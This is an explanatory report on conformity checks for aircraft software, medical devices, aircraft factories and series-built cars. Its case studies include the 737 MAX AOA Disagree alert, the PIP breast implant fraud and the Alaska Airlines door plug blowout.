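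A CRC offers little protection against sabotage, because someone who knows the method can alter a file and then adjust four more bytes to restore the original CRC value. A cryptographic hash, which AI developers can also compute for a model's weights, makes such tampering far harder to hide.

Some software also reads its settings from a separate file, which DO-178C calls a *parameter data item file*. Such a file might store the angle at which a stall warning sounds. If somebody enters 41 degrees instead of 14, the warning will come much too late, but the executable's part number and CRC will be unchanged. DO-178C, unlike the previous version, therefore requires developers to identify each of these files and verify that its contents are correct and complete. They also need a way to decide when a new data file calls for new tests of the program that reads it.

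### Checking the build before a test

The conformity inspections in the previous section also apply to software under section 21.33 of the aviation regulations. Order 8110.49A divides them into an inspection of the software in its unit and a later inspection of the installation in the aircraft.

Suppose a company wants to test a cockpit display computer in its laboratory and use the result for approval. An FAA engineer, or an authorised designee, first establishes that the software baseline complies with its type design and with the developer's plans. The engineer then sends an inspector a request to verify four things:

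1. The build and load files came from the controlled software library.
2. Staff followed the approved instructions for building and loading the software.
3. The part number, version and any integrity check are right in the unit itself.
4. The test set-up matches the approved test plan.

The library check guards against a programmer supplying a private copy with an unrecorded fix. Watching the build can reveal a wrong compiler setting, and checking the unit can reveal that a technician loaded last month's version. Companies sometimes use special software to run the hardware during a test, such as one for heat or vibration. The company must also verify and control that software, and the inspector checks it as part of the test set-up. Such a test provides evidence about the hardware, but not about the software that customers will receive.

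The installation inspection comes before official ground or flight tests on the aircraft. The inspector can watch technicians load the software, compare the CRC and see the system start correctly. Or the inspector can read the manufacturer's records, which should show when and how technicians loaded the software and give the part and serial numbers of the hardware. The records are more convenient, but an inspector who relies on them will repeat any mistake in them. The FAA reduces this risk by expecting the loading procedure to give an error when part numbers don't match.

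Neither inspection establishes that the software meets its requirements. Engineers judge that mainly through reviews during development, which rely primarily on sampling. A reviewer might follow one requirement through the design, source code and executable to the tests and their results. If programmers got one of 1,000 requirements wrong and the reviewer follows 20 chosen at random, the chance that the sample includes the wrong one is 2 percent. The developer's own tests must therefore catch most such mistakes. The FAA's effort also depends on how much harm a software failure could do. Its optional worksheets suggest medium or high involvement for the most critical software, level A, and low involvement for level D.

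The order still appears to be in force. The FAA's list *Software & Airborne Electronic Hardware*, last updated in May 2024, includes it, and GlobalSpec's standards catalogue marks it as active. The order's chapter on inspections is somewhat dated, since it cites DO-178B, the 1992 version of the standard, but it says that its conformity concepts should apply whatever method an applicant uses.

### After a one-line change

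Changing one line of source code normally produces a new executable with a new CRC, which the old test results do not automatically cover. Repeating every test after every change would be very expensive, so developers begin with an *impact analysis*. They work out which requirements the line helps implement, which other parts of the program use its result and whether it affects timing or memory. They then repeat the reviews and tests for the affected parts, and usually run some general tests in case they missed something. Finally, they give the changed software a new version and part number and update the configuration index.

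This selective re-verification depends on the accuracy of the impact analysis. If an engineer misses a connection between two functions, nobody repeats the test that would expose the problem. To address this risk when a developer moves existing software to a different processor, the FAA guide always calls for at least a minimal set of tests of the software and hardware together.

### The 737 MAX alert

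A small software change disabled an alert on most Boeing 737 MAX aircraft delivered before the first fatal crash, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report from company records and interviews.

The aircraft has a sensor on each side that measures the *angle of attack* (AOA), the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The "AOA Disagree" alert, a standard feature, should light up when the two readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Airlines could also buy an optional dial, the AOA indicator, that displays the angle. Boeing and Rockwell Collins, the supplier that wrote the software, went back and forth on whether the alert should depend on the dial.

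| Date | Event | Does the alert need the dial? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | A joint review produces a Boeing requirement | Yes |
| June 2014 | Collins finds the requirement unclear and queries it | Unclear |
| November 2014 | Boeing answers in a second review | No |
| January–April 2015 | Collins delivers several builds | No |
| July 2015 | Collins fixes a different fault, and Boeing accepts the fix | Yes |

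Boeing had reported the other fault in May 2015. The alert could light up even when one side had no valid sensor reading, which made the comparison meaningless. Collins fixed this by making the software confirm that the dial was on display before showing the alert, so the alert could never appear on an aircraft without the dial. Boeing retested the software, found that the original fault was gone and closed the problem report on 29 July. Nobody seems to have noticed that the fix had undone the decision of the previous November.

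The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, and Boeing discovered the problem that August, three months after airlines began flying the plane. Boeing's internal review concluded that the missing alert did not make the aircraft unsafe. The company decided to wait for a software update planned for 2020, and a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year later it gave Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, a pilots' manual that still described a working alert.

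By November 2018 Boeing had delivered about 250 of the aircraft. Fewer than 20 percent had the dial, so the alert did not work on about 200 of them. The committee states in its timeline that Boeing delivered all 200 knowingly. That number is probably too high, because deliveries began before Boeing discovered the fault, but the company kept delivering affected aircraft for more than a year after the discovery.

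Whether these aircraft conformed depends on which part of the type design an inspector compares them with. The committee does not describe any aircraft with the wrong build installed, so a check of part numbers and CRCs would presumably have found no problem. But the approved design also called for a working alert on every aircraft. The approved executable did not match the description of what it should do, so exact copies of it did not match the description either.

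The FAA's acting administrator, Dan Elwell, told the committee in a letter of 11 July 2019 that the alert was not necessary to meet safety regulations, but that once it was part of the approved type design, it was "required to be installed and functional on ...". When the committee published its report in September 2020, it knew of no FAA penalty against Boeing over the alert.

It is less clear how much the missing alert mattered for safety. False angle-of-attack data set off MCAS in both fatal crashes, and neither airline had bought the dial. On the Lion Air aircraft, mechanics had fitted a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees wrong, more than twice the difference needed for the alert. The Indonesian investigators concluded that the alert's absence had reduced the crew's awareness of the situation. Boeing and the FAA did not consider the alert critical to safety, and an FAA review board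 found in February 2019 that its absence was not an unsafe condition. On the flight before the crash, the crew saw other warnings, including airspeed and altitude disagreements. A working alert would have pointed more directly to the sensors, but it is impossible to know whether mechanics would have replaced the faulty sensor.

Exact configuration records still had some value. Once Boeing understood the fault, it could identify the affected aircraft from their equipment lists without inspecting each one, and one corrected build could fix them all. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing gave Collins revised requirements on 14 November 2018 instead of waiting until 2020. The FAA certified the new software on 25 February 2019.

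Boeing had decided in November 2014 that the alert should not depend on the dial. It could have checked this in 2015 with two tests, feeding conflicting sensor readings to a display with the dial and to one without it. The alert would have worked in the first test and failed in the second, revealing the fault. Testers cannot try every combination of options on an aircraft, since even ten on-off options have 1,024 combinations, but checking this decision did not require them to.

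## Testing medical devices on production-equivalent units

A company developing a medical device usually builds its first working prototypes in a laboratory or machine shop and sets up a production line later. US rules allow it to use these prototypes even in clinical studies, provided it has checked their safety as far as it can. But for the final check that the device suits its users, the company needs units from the production line or *production-equivalent units*, which it builds another way and can show to be equivalent.

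### Verification and validation

*Design verification* checks that a design meets its written specification, while *design validation* checks that the device meets its users' needs. *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a set of FDA training slides by Tartal, gives the example of a portable device that should weigh 3 pounds, give or take one. Engineers can verify the weight with a scale, but a 4-pound device that meets the specification could still be too heavy for its users. To validate the device, the engineers put production units in the emergency bags of Coast Guard crews, who report whether they notice the extra weight.

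Under the old US rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Design controls* (2014), only validation had to use production units. Section 820.30(g) required companies to validate a design on "initial production units, lots, or batches, or their equivalents", under real or simulated conditions of use. Section 820.30(f), on verification, did not mention production units, so engineers could verify much of a design on a prototype or by calculation. FDA was stricter in its explanation of the rule, *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996), where it said that final verification must also include tests of actual production devices.

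The FDA distrusted prototypes because they are seldom the same as the devices a company sells. Their workmanship may be better than the factory's, as with hand-finished aircraft parts. According to FDA guidance from 1997, some companies had their best assembly workers build the test articles. Engineers also tend to alter a design to make it easier to manufacture. An engineer who carries a device to the test site in a briefcase will also miss problems caused by its packaging, such as static electricity that damages the electronics.

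In 1990, after a study of recalls, Congress authorised the FDA to regulate device design. The FDA attributed about 44 percent of the quality problems behind voluntary recalls from October 1983 to September 1989 to design errors that adequate design controls might have prevented. Tartal's slides give this as 44 percent of recalls, which is slightly different because one recall can involve several problems. The figure covers every kind of design control, including written requirements and reviews, so it does not show how many recalls tests on production units would have prevented. Such tests can also catch manufacturing faults, which fall outside the 44 percent. A later study attributed more than 90 percent of software failures to design-related errors, usually a failure to validate the software before routine production.

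### The rule since February 2026

The Quality Management System Regulation replaced the old rule on 2 February 2026. It incorporates ISO 13485:2016, an international standard for device makers. FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) describes the standard's requirements as "substantially similar" overall to the agency's own. The design requirements apply to all moderate-risk and high-risk devices and to a few low-risk ones.

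Clause 7.3.7 of ISO 13485:2016 requires a company to validate a device on representative product and to record why it chose that product, as Hoxey, a former chair of the ISO committee responsible for the standard, explains in *Expert Commentary on BS EN ISO 13485:2016*. *ISO 13485 Checklist*, a guide for auditors from the software vendor GoAudits, still includes a question under this clause about whether the company used initial production units or equivalents. The choice of units has therefore probably changed little, but companies must now explain it in more cases. In 1996 the FDA asked for a justification only when a company used equivalents. Now a company that uses its first production units must also record its reasons, such as why units from one of its two factories can represent both.

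The new rule is looser in one respect, because the old one required every design review to include someone not directly responsible for the work under review. ISO 13485 does not explicitly require an independent reviewer, an official said at a January 2026 town hall transcribed in FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), although the agency still expects meaningful oversight. An independent reviewer matters for equivalence because a design team that has already tested its prototypes has a strong interest in counting those results as evidence about production units.

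Companies also need records of which units they tested. In one case, a manager told inspectors that the company had validated its LVT100 device on initial production units. The validation reports gave no serial numbers, and the company had not kept production records for the devices, so nobody could check whether this was true. In a warning letter, the FDA concluded that the company could not demonstrate that it had met the requirement.

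### A pump with a machined housing

Suppose a company develops an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. A workshop machines the prototype housings from blocks of plastic, while a factory makes the production housings by injecting the same plastic, molten, into a steel mould. Both versions follow the same drawing, but moulded plastic shrinks as it cools, may warp, and can be weak along lines where two streams of plastic met.

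To use results from the prototypes in the final validation, the company must document how it built them and how that process was similar to and different from initial production. It must then justify, for each test, why the results hold for production pumps despite each difference, because the effect of a difference varies from test to test.

| Result on the prototype | How the housing could affect it | Does it count for the moulded pump? |
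|---|---|---|
| Nurses set the dose correctly | Position and feel of the buttons | Yes, if these are the same |
| The pump delivers the drug at the set rate | Alignment of the pumping mechanism | Only if the moulded housing holds the parts equally well |
| Spilled fluid stays out | Gap between the two halves | Only if measurements show that the gap stays small enough |
| The pump survives a fall from a bed | Weak lines in the plastic | No, the company should drop moulded pumps |

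Suppose the seal keeps fluid out as long as the gap is below 0.30 mm. In the machined housings, the gap averages 0.10 mm with a standard deviation of 0.02 mm, and all ten prototypes stay dry. In the moulded housings, it averages 0.18 mm with a standard deviation of 0.05 mm. If the gaps are normally distributed, about one in 120 pumps with moulded housings will leak.

Repeating the fluid test on ten moulded pumps would probably not reveal this, because there is about a 92 percent chance that all ten would stay dry. Measuring their gaps would show that the average had almost doubled and the spread had grown. As in any equivalence argument, the company should set the acceptable difference before measuring.

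The FDA's 1997 guidance mentions electrical shielding as one possible reason to choose machined aluminium for a housing. A pump that resists radio interference in an aluminium prototype housing may not do so in a plastic production one, so the company would have to repeat the interference test however well the factory moulded the plastic.

### Design transfer and process validation

*Design transfer* means turning a finished design into instructions that a factory can follow. The old rule required procedures to ensure that the design was translated correctly. According to Tartal, clause 7.3.8 of ISO 13485 also requires a company to verify that the design is suitable for manufacturing before fixing the production specifications. These specifications can include physical objects, such as the mould for the pump housing.

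Gaps in the specifications often become apparent only after some of the designers and production staff have left. While a product is new, they talk constantly and fill the gaps in conversation. The FDA describes a feeding pump whose software came from a contractor, who delivered only a master memory chip and then withdrew after a dispute. The manufacturer copied the chip into every machine, so the pumps' software matched. But when pumps began to behave erratically, the manufacturer had no source code and could not investigate the problem or maintain the software. A mandatory recall followed, and all known units were destroyed.

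*Process validation* means establishing that a manufacturing process consistently yields products that meet their specifications. ISO 13485 requires it wherever later inspection cannot or does not check the result, so that defects would appear only in use. BSI's *From Prototype to Production* (2026), a training presentation from a body that certifies device makers, lists computer-controlled machining among the processes that a company can verify and injection moulding among those it should validate. Changing from a machined housing to a moulded one therefore means the company should validate the moulding process, because an inspector can measure the thickness of a moulded wall but cannot easily see whether it will crack.

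Engineers usually validate a process in three stages. For the pump housing, they might proceed as follows:

1. **Installation qualification:** They confirm that the factory has installed, connected and calibrated the moulding machine correctly.
2. **Operational qualification:** They run the machine at the limits of its permitted settings, such as the highest and lowest plastic temperatures, and check that the housings still meet the specification.
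3. **Performance qualification:** Ordinary operators make several batches under routine conditions, and the engineers check that the results stay consistent.

In 1996 the FDA described three production runs as the accepted standard, although it dropped a proposal to write that number into the design rule. If one run in five were bad, three in a row would still succeed about half the time. Most of the assurance therefore has to come from measurements within each run and from knowing, after the second stage, how far the settings can vary before the quality of the housings drops.

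Companies may need to validate a process again after they change a material, move a machine or alter the design. A second, identical moulding machine needs its own installation check, but BSI says that the other two stages may not need full repetition. Some companies neglect this work. BSI's reviewers commonly see attempts to justify the absence of process validation after a design change, and RAPS's *The Medical Device Validation Handbook* reports that FDA inspectors cited inadequate process validation 86 times in 2022. (For AI-enabled devices, companies can agree plans for some future changes with the FDA in advance.)

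A design change that looks minor can cause serious failures if it gets little testing. One manufacturer found that moisture made a ventilator valve stick, so it made the disc inside slightly heavier and did little testing. After the new valves entered production, significant numbers failed because the heavier disc forced the valve's cage apart. This failure led to a safety recall, and the FDA guidance describes it as more serious than the original one.

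### The PIP breast implants

None of these methods works if the manufacturer lies about what it puts in the product. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), once the world's third-largest supplier of breast implants, had approval for implants filled with medical-grade silicone gel from one authorised supplier. Health authorities found that it had instead used industrial-grade gel in 75 percent of its implants (Medical Xpress, 2013). The industrial gel was seven times cheaper (Medical Xpress, 2017). The fraud came to light in 2010, after surgeons noticed an unusual number of ruptures.

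Estimates of the number of patients with PIP implants vary. DW's *European court rules women have little chance of compensation* (2017) reports about 300,000 women in 65 countries. *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling*, from the London barristers' set Crown Office Chambers, reports up to 400,000, including 47,000 in the UK.

The German company TÜV Rheinland had certified the implants as a *notified body*, an organisation that a European government authorises to assess manufacturers. It maintained that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). But DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence held that TÜV should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of authorised gel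 PIP bought and the number of implants it made. If three-quarters of the implants contained unauthorised gel, the authorised purchases would have covered only about a quarter of production, which an auditor could have calculated from the invoices and production totals.

The courts took years to reach that view. A lower French court found TÜV liable in 2013, and the Aix appeal court cleared it in 2015. In January 2017 a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay a provisional €3,000 to each of 20,000 women, or €60 million in all. A month later, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general obligation to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or business records. By ruling out only a general obligation, the court left open whether suspicious circumstances could create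 one.

France's highest court ordered a retrial in October 2018 (Hielard and Taix, 2018). According to Physician's Weekly, it held that TÜV should have made surprise visits and checked the implants and the documents on raw materials. In February 2021 the Aix court awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women. That May the Paris appeal court also found TÜV negligent, although TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) points out that the court dismissed many plaintiffs' claims.

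The criminal courts sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison and a €75,000 fine, Mediapart reported, and treated TÜV as a victim of the fraud. TÜV says it could not have detected the deception. The criminal and civil findings are compatible because a certifier can be the victim of a fraud it should have noticed.

European rules changed well before the litigation ended. In September 2013 the European Commission said that notified bodies must carry out random, unannounced factory audits and check whether manufacturers have substituted or adulterated raw materials. According to BSI, the EU's current device regulation also requires a manufacturer's technical file to describe its production processes and their validation and to identify its suppliers' sites. PIP could have supplied a convincing file, so the unannounced audits are the more useful safeguard.

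A small sample would have been enough for such a visit. If 75 percent of the implants in the warehouse contained industrial gel, the chance that three picked at random would all contain the approved gel is less than 2 percent. A chemical test that could distinguish the two gels would therefore almost certainly have exposed the fraud. A sample that small could miss a much rarer substitution, but a rarer substitution would also save the manufacturer far less money.

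## Approving and supervising the aircraft factory

The FAA approves an aircraft factory separately from the design it builds. A type certificate depends on tests of a few aircraft that the applicant and the FAA inspected with special care. Those tests are little evidence that ordinary shifts in a large factory can build the same design hundreds of times a year. A factory changes constantly as staff leave and suppliers fall behind schedule, so the FAA has to keep supervising it after approving it.

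Under the regulations in eCFR, a manufacturer that has a type certificate but no factory approval can build aircraft for only six months, unless the FAA agrees otherwise. The manufacturer must sign a statement of conformity for each aircraft, and the FAA must inspect the aircraft and find that it matches the type design. The manufacturer must also fly each aircraft, partly to establish that it has the "same range and degree of control as the prototype aircraft".

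After that, the manufacturer needs a *production certificate*, the FAA's approval of its organisation and quality system for building particular models. In effect, the FAA then accepts evidence about the factory in place of evidence about each aircraft. A new aircraft from a certified factory qualifies for its airworthiness certificate "without further showing", though the FAA may choose to inspect it.

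### What the quality system must contain

Section 21.137 of the US aviation regulations requires the manufacturer to have a written quality system that ensures every product and part conforms to its approved design and is safe to operate. The current list of requirements dates from the FAA's *Production and Airworthiness Approvals, Part Marking, and Miscellaneous Amendments* (2009), which followed a 2006 proposal to standardise quality requirements for all production approval holders. The list has 15 elements, which fall into seven groups.

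| Group | Required procedures | A fault they should prevent or catch |
|---|---|---|
| Design data | Control of drawings and of the quality system's own documents | A mechanic works from last year's drawing |
| Suppliers | Checks that supplied parts conform, and a way to report bad parts already shipped | A supplier discovers a cracked batch after delivery |
| Processes | Control of manufacturing steps, handling and storage | An oven runs too cool during heat treatment |
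| Inspection | Inspections and tests, including a flight of each aircraft; calibrated gauges; records of inspection status | A worn gauge passes a thin spar |
| Nonconforming parts | Separation of bad parts, decisions by authorised people only, destruction of scrap, correction of causes | A rejected bracket goes back on the shelf |
| Escapes | Analysis of faulty products that have left the system, and of failures in service | An airline finds a loose bolt that other aircraft may share |
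| Records and audits | Storage of quality records, internal audits, control of release documents | Nobody can establish who inspected a part |

A *quality escape* is a product that has left the manufacturer's quality system without conforming to its design. The regulation is written on the assumption that escapes will happen, and it requires manufacturers to analyse and correct them.

The manufacturer must describe the whole system in a manual that the FAA approves, and name a manager who is accountable for production. It must also tell the FAA immediately about any change that may affect conformity. The production certificate does not expire, but the FAA can suspend or revoke it.

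Many of these procedures depend on accurate records. An inspector cannot re-examine every finished installation each day, and normally relies on a database to see which ones colleagues have accepted. If a mechanic takes an accepted installation apart without recording the work, the database still lists it as accepted.

### From the factory's approval to a single aircraft

A production certificate covers only the models in its *production limitation record*, an attached list that gives the type certificate number and model of every product the holder may build. Boeing's approval to build one version of the 737 therefore does not extend to the next version.

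In 2026 the FAA approved the design and production of two new versions of the 737 MAX at the same time. On 3 August it issued an amended type certificate for the 737-7, the smallest version, and an updated production limitation record that authorises Boeing to begin producing it (FAA, 2026). The agency had required design changes to the flight-control software, the crew alerts and the engine anti-ice system. For production, it said its inspectors would remain at Boeing's factories.

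CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026) reports that the larger 737-10 received the same pair of documents on 20 October, when Boeing had 1,555 orders for it. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* reports nearly 1,000 test flights and more than 2,000 flight hours. The test flights provide a lot of evidence about the design but hardly any about whether the factory will assemble all the ordered aircraft correctly.

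At the last stage of production, each aircraft needs its own *airworthiness certificate*. The certificate stays in force as long as the aircraft is registered in the United States and maintained according to the rules, unless the FAA withdraws it.

### Company employees who act for the FAA

The FAA can let a manufacturer's own employees issue airworthiness certificates. Under *Organization Designation Authorization* (ODA), it authorises a company, rather than individual designees, to perform certification work on its behalf. FAA (2026) describes Boeing's ODA unit as an independent group that sits within the company and represents the agency. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the unit's members "act with FAA authority".

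The main argument for delegation is that the FAA has few inspectors. In September 2023 it had 23 inspectors and 11 engineers to supervise Boeing's production, and only five of the inspectors worked on the 737. Boeing was building about 30 to 38 of those aircraft a month, or six to eight for each inspector. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, argued in 2026 that returning the final certificates to Boeing would let FAA staff spend more time on risks earlier in the manufacturing process. This is a good argument because interior panels hide much of the structure by the end of the line.

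Any designee on a company's payroll faces a conflict of interest, because refusing a certificate can delay a sale and make trouble for colleagues. Even an honest employee, when tired, may give the company the benefit of the doubt. A 2015 settlement over alleged quality and certification lapses resolved 13 FAA enforcement reports and required Boeing to set up internal audits of its designee unit. The auditors also work for Boeing, however, so they remove only part of the conflict.

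### The door plug that came off in flight

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The aircraft was climbing through 14,830 feet with 177 people on board. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the two seats nearest the hole were empty. *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traced the cause to the factory.

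The panel was a *door plug*, which fills an exit opening that the airline does not use. It measures about 29 by 59 inches, and four bolts stop it from sliding upward off the fittings that hold it in. Investigators found none of the damage around the bolt holes that bolts would have caused if they had been in place when the plug moved, and concluded that all four had been missing since before Boeing delivered the aircraft. The plug had moved upward by fractions of an inch on earlier flights until it came free.

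The bolts were in place when the fuselage arrived at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, from the supplier Spirit AeroSystems. But five rivets beside the plug were faulty, and on 1 September 2023 Boeing asked Spirit's staff at Renton to fix them. On 6 September a mechanic working for Spirit recorded that he had replaced the rivets. Boeing's quality staff found that somebody had only painted over them. Spirit said the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another one he was working on that day. The inspection caught the incorrect record because the staff compared it with the aircraft.

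To replace the rivets properly, Boeing had to open the plug. Its procedures required a *removal record*, which cancels the earlier acceptance of an installation and lists the steps and inspections needed to restore it. According to a note in Boeing's tracking system on 17 September, staff would have to write one before opening the plug. The plug was open by 10:53 the next morning, but the NTSB found no removal record.

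Only Boeing's door team was allowed to work on plugs, and the team rarely had to open one. Its most experienced member, who had worked on 737 doors for about 25 years, was on leave on 18 and 19 September. None of the four colleagues the NTSB interviewed had ever opened a plug. Somebody closed the plug on the evening of 19 September, when no member of the door team was on duty. A photograph sent at about 18:39 shows it shut, with no bolts in the three visible positions.

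Without a removal record, nothing prompted an inspection of the closed plug. An inspector signed off the rivet job on 20 September after checking that colleagues had signed for every step, and by then the interior wall panels covered the plug. She told investigators that signing off did not involve looking at the aircraft. The NTSB never established who opened or closed the plug. Boeing kept its security video for only 30 days, and the accident happened more than three months after the plug was closed.

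The design called for four bolts and this aircraft had none, so the failure was in production. The FAA ordered inspections of 171 aircraft of the type. Operators inspected all of them except the accident aircraft and one that could not be inspected because of sanctions, and found every bolt in place. A random check of 59 of the 171 would have missed the one defective aircraft about two times in three.

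A better design could still have made the mistake harder to make. The plug could look properly closed without its bolts, and workers could fit the wall panels over it. Boeing and Spirit have since developed extra retaining devices that block the panels until the devices are engaged, and cords that leave removed bolts hanging in view. In May 2025, Boeing expected new aircraft to have these features in 2026, after the FAA certified the change.

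### What the NTSB found at Boeing and the FAA

The NTSB blamed the accident on Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. The instruction on removing parts was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases where workers had to record a removal. Boeing had revised it substantially 11 times in ten years. A manager said each attempt to clarify it had made it more complex.

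On-the-job training was unstructured and focused on routine tasks. This became riskier after Boeing lost many experienced workers following the 737 MAX crashes and during the pandemic, then hired quickly from 2022. One executive said the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly half to between 25 and 30 percent in a decade. Boeing never formally assessed the risks of this change.

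It is hard to tell how often workers skipped removal records, because a search of Boeing's production database could find only documented cases. The search found 62 openings or removals of door plugs on 28 aircraft since 2018, all with proper records. From 2018 to 2023, Boeing and the FAA raised 16 compliance issues involving the instruction, across all production lines, which suggests a wider problem. One that Boeing disclosed involved a wing panel that came off in flight.

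Michael Graham, a member of the NTSB's board, wrote that even if Boeing had documented the removal and replaced the bolts, its systems might not have prevented a similar accident. The repeated compliance issues support his view, but the inspections of the other aircraft show that Boeing's workers almost always put the bolts back.

The NTSB named the FAA's ineffective supervision as a contributing cause. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors completed 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 suspected violations, 33 of them in the control of manufacturing processes. None specifically mentioned the removal instruction, although FAA staff knew of past problems with it. The agency had accepted Boeing's corrective actions each time, but its record systems did not help inspectors recognise that the same problem kept returning. The FAA also destroyed records of investigated violations five years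 after closing a case, unless someone asked to keep them longer.

The FAA's method of ranking factories by risk was not much help either. It put Renton in the highest category, but the size of Boeing's operation alone guaranteed that rating, so inspectors could not use it to tell whether the factory was getting worse. None of the inspectors interviewed knew how the method determined which areas they should examine.

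In the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), chairwoman Jennifer Homendy said of Boeing and the FAA, "The safety deficiencies that led to this accident should have been evident." The board could not determine whether pressure to keep production moving had contributed. It had interviewed relatively few employees, and a long work stoppage at Boeing prevented a wider survey.

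Boeing has changed several of the practices involved. Its software now lets only workers with extra training start a removal. New members of the door team must watch each task, do it with help and then do it under supervision ten times. Managers must assess the risk and plan how to control it before an aircraft with key work unfinished can move to the next position on the line.

### Supervision of Boeing since 2019

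The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two fatal crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of poor production quality. The measure suited the 787's problems better, because the 737 MAX crashes stemmed largely from the design of MCAS, a flight-control function, and a final inspection cannot correct a design flaw.

The door plug also showed the limits of taking the certificates away from Boeing. Boeing had no authority to issue them for the 737 MAX in 2023, so the FAA must have issued the Alaska aircraft's certificate. An FAA inspector at the end of the line was independent of Boeing but had no record that the plug had been removed. The plug was visible from outside the aircraft, but the inspector would have needed to take off an interior wall panel to see that the bolts were missing.

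After the accident, the FAA put more inspectors in the factories and set out to hire more than 15 staff. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue certificates again for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks with the FAA. After eight months of data, the FAA reported "comparable production quality findings" from both. It restored Boeing's full authority to issue them from 20 July 2026.

Alternating weeks made the comparison reasonably fair, because both groups inspected aircraft from the same factories. If Boeing's staff had been approving aircraft without inspecting them properly, they should have recorded noticeably fewer common faults than the FAA. However, the FAA's announcement gave no figures, and Boeing's staff knew that the agency was comparing results.

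Rare faults are harder to compare. Suppose each side inspected 150 aircraft and 2 percent had a serious fault. If the FAA found every fault, it would expect to find three. A Boeing team that missed half of the faults would still find three or more about one time in five, by chance. And if both sides missed the same hidden fault, as they might with missing bolts behind a wall panel, their findings would still match.

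After the accident, the FAA also barred Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production, which in effect capped output near the existing rate of about 30 to 38 aircraft a month. A cap gives inexperienced workers more time and reduces the temptation to push unfinished jobs down the line, but it does not directly fix confusing instructions or missing records.

Output has since risen well above that level. By June 2026 Boeing was testing a rate of 47 a month and was cautious about increasing it to 52, according to CAPA's *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month*. In September its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said output was taking longer than planned to stabilize at 47 because wing production had lagged, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. The last time Boeing built about 52 a month was before the crashes, when its workforce was more experienced.

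## Checking series-built cars against the approved type

A busy car assembly line finishes about one vehicle a minute, so no authority could inspect every car. After European regulators approve a type, they rely on the maker to check its own production. The regulators audit those checks and test a small number of cars themselves.

### From a representative car to a certificate

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), a manufacturer applies to one member state's approval authority and submits a folder of drawings, data and photographs that describe the type. It must declare that no other authority has refused or withdrawn approval of the same type, so it can't take a rejected type to another authority.

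A *technical service*, a laboratory or assessment body designated by the authority, then tests vehicles representative of the type. If the procedure allows a range of values for a test setting, the technical service may choose any value in it, which makes it harder to tune a car to one known setting. But the manufacturer supplies the vehicles, so the result depends heavily on whether they are representative. Daihatsu specially prepared some of its test cars, and Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the test.

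If the type passes, the authority issues a type-approval certificate. The manufacturer then issues a *certificate of conformity* for each car it builds, declaring that the car matches the approved type and meets the rules that applied when it was made.

A type can include many *variants* and *versions*, as long as they share the features listed in an annex to the regulation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1706* (2025), which sets the test rules for the new Euro 7 emission standard, prohibits cars of one emissions type from differing in anything that has a non-negligible influence on tailpipe emissions, such as the kind and order of their catalysts and filters.

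Cars in one emissions type can differ in weight, tyres and air resistance, and therefore in fuel use. Technical services usually test a car near each end of the range and calculate the values in between. If the lightest, most aerodynamic version emits 120 grams of carbon dioxide (CO2) per kilometre and the heaviest emits 140, a version whose energy demand lies halfway between them gets an official figure of 130. The calculation is reasonable for weight and drag, which have a fairly predictable effect on fuel use, but it would not reveal a fault that affected only the middle version.

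### What Annex IV requires of the factory

Annex IV of the European Union regulation sets out *conformity of production*, the checks that series-built cars keep matching the approved type. They begin before the authority grants approval, with an *initial assessment* of the manufacturer's quality system. The authority can assess the factory itself, rely on an assessment by its counterpart in another member state, or accept a certificate to an international quality standard such as ISO 9001. Accepting a certificate takes the authority little work, but the evidence is rather indirect because it covers the factory's procedures, not whether its cars match a particular type. The authority may not rely on the certificate alone if a member state has recently withdrawn one of the manufacturer's approvals because of poor production control.

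The manufacturer and the authority agree a written control plan for each approval, with tests or checks at set intervals. The manufacturer must have access to the equipment for these tests and checks, and must keep the results for up to ten years. It must also analyse the results to make sure the product's characteristics stay stable, allowing for normal variation in production.

If a set of samples shows that cars do not conform, the manufacturer must take and test further samples and do whatever is necessary to restore the production process so that cars conform again. Sample sizes come from the separate rules on emissions, brakes and other subjects, not from Annex IV.

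After approval, the authority audits the factory at least once every three years, or more often if its risk assessment warrants it. Inspectors read the test records and may pick cars at random for testing in the manufacturer's laboratory or at a technical service. If they find the factory's controls unsatisfactory or want to verify the factory's test results, they must send samples to a technical service. The authority can withdraw the approval if the cars produced no longer match the approved type.

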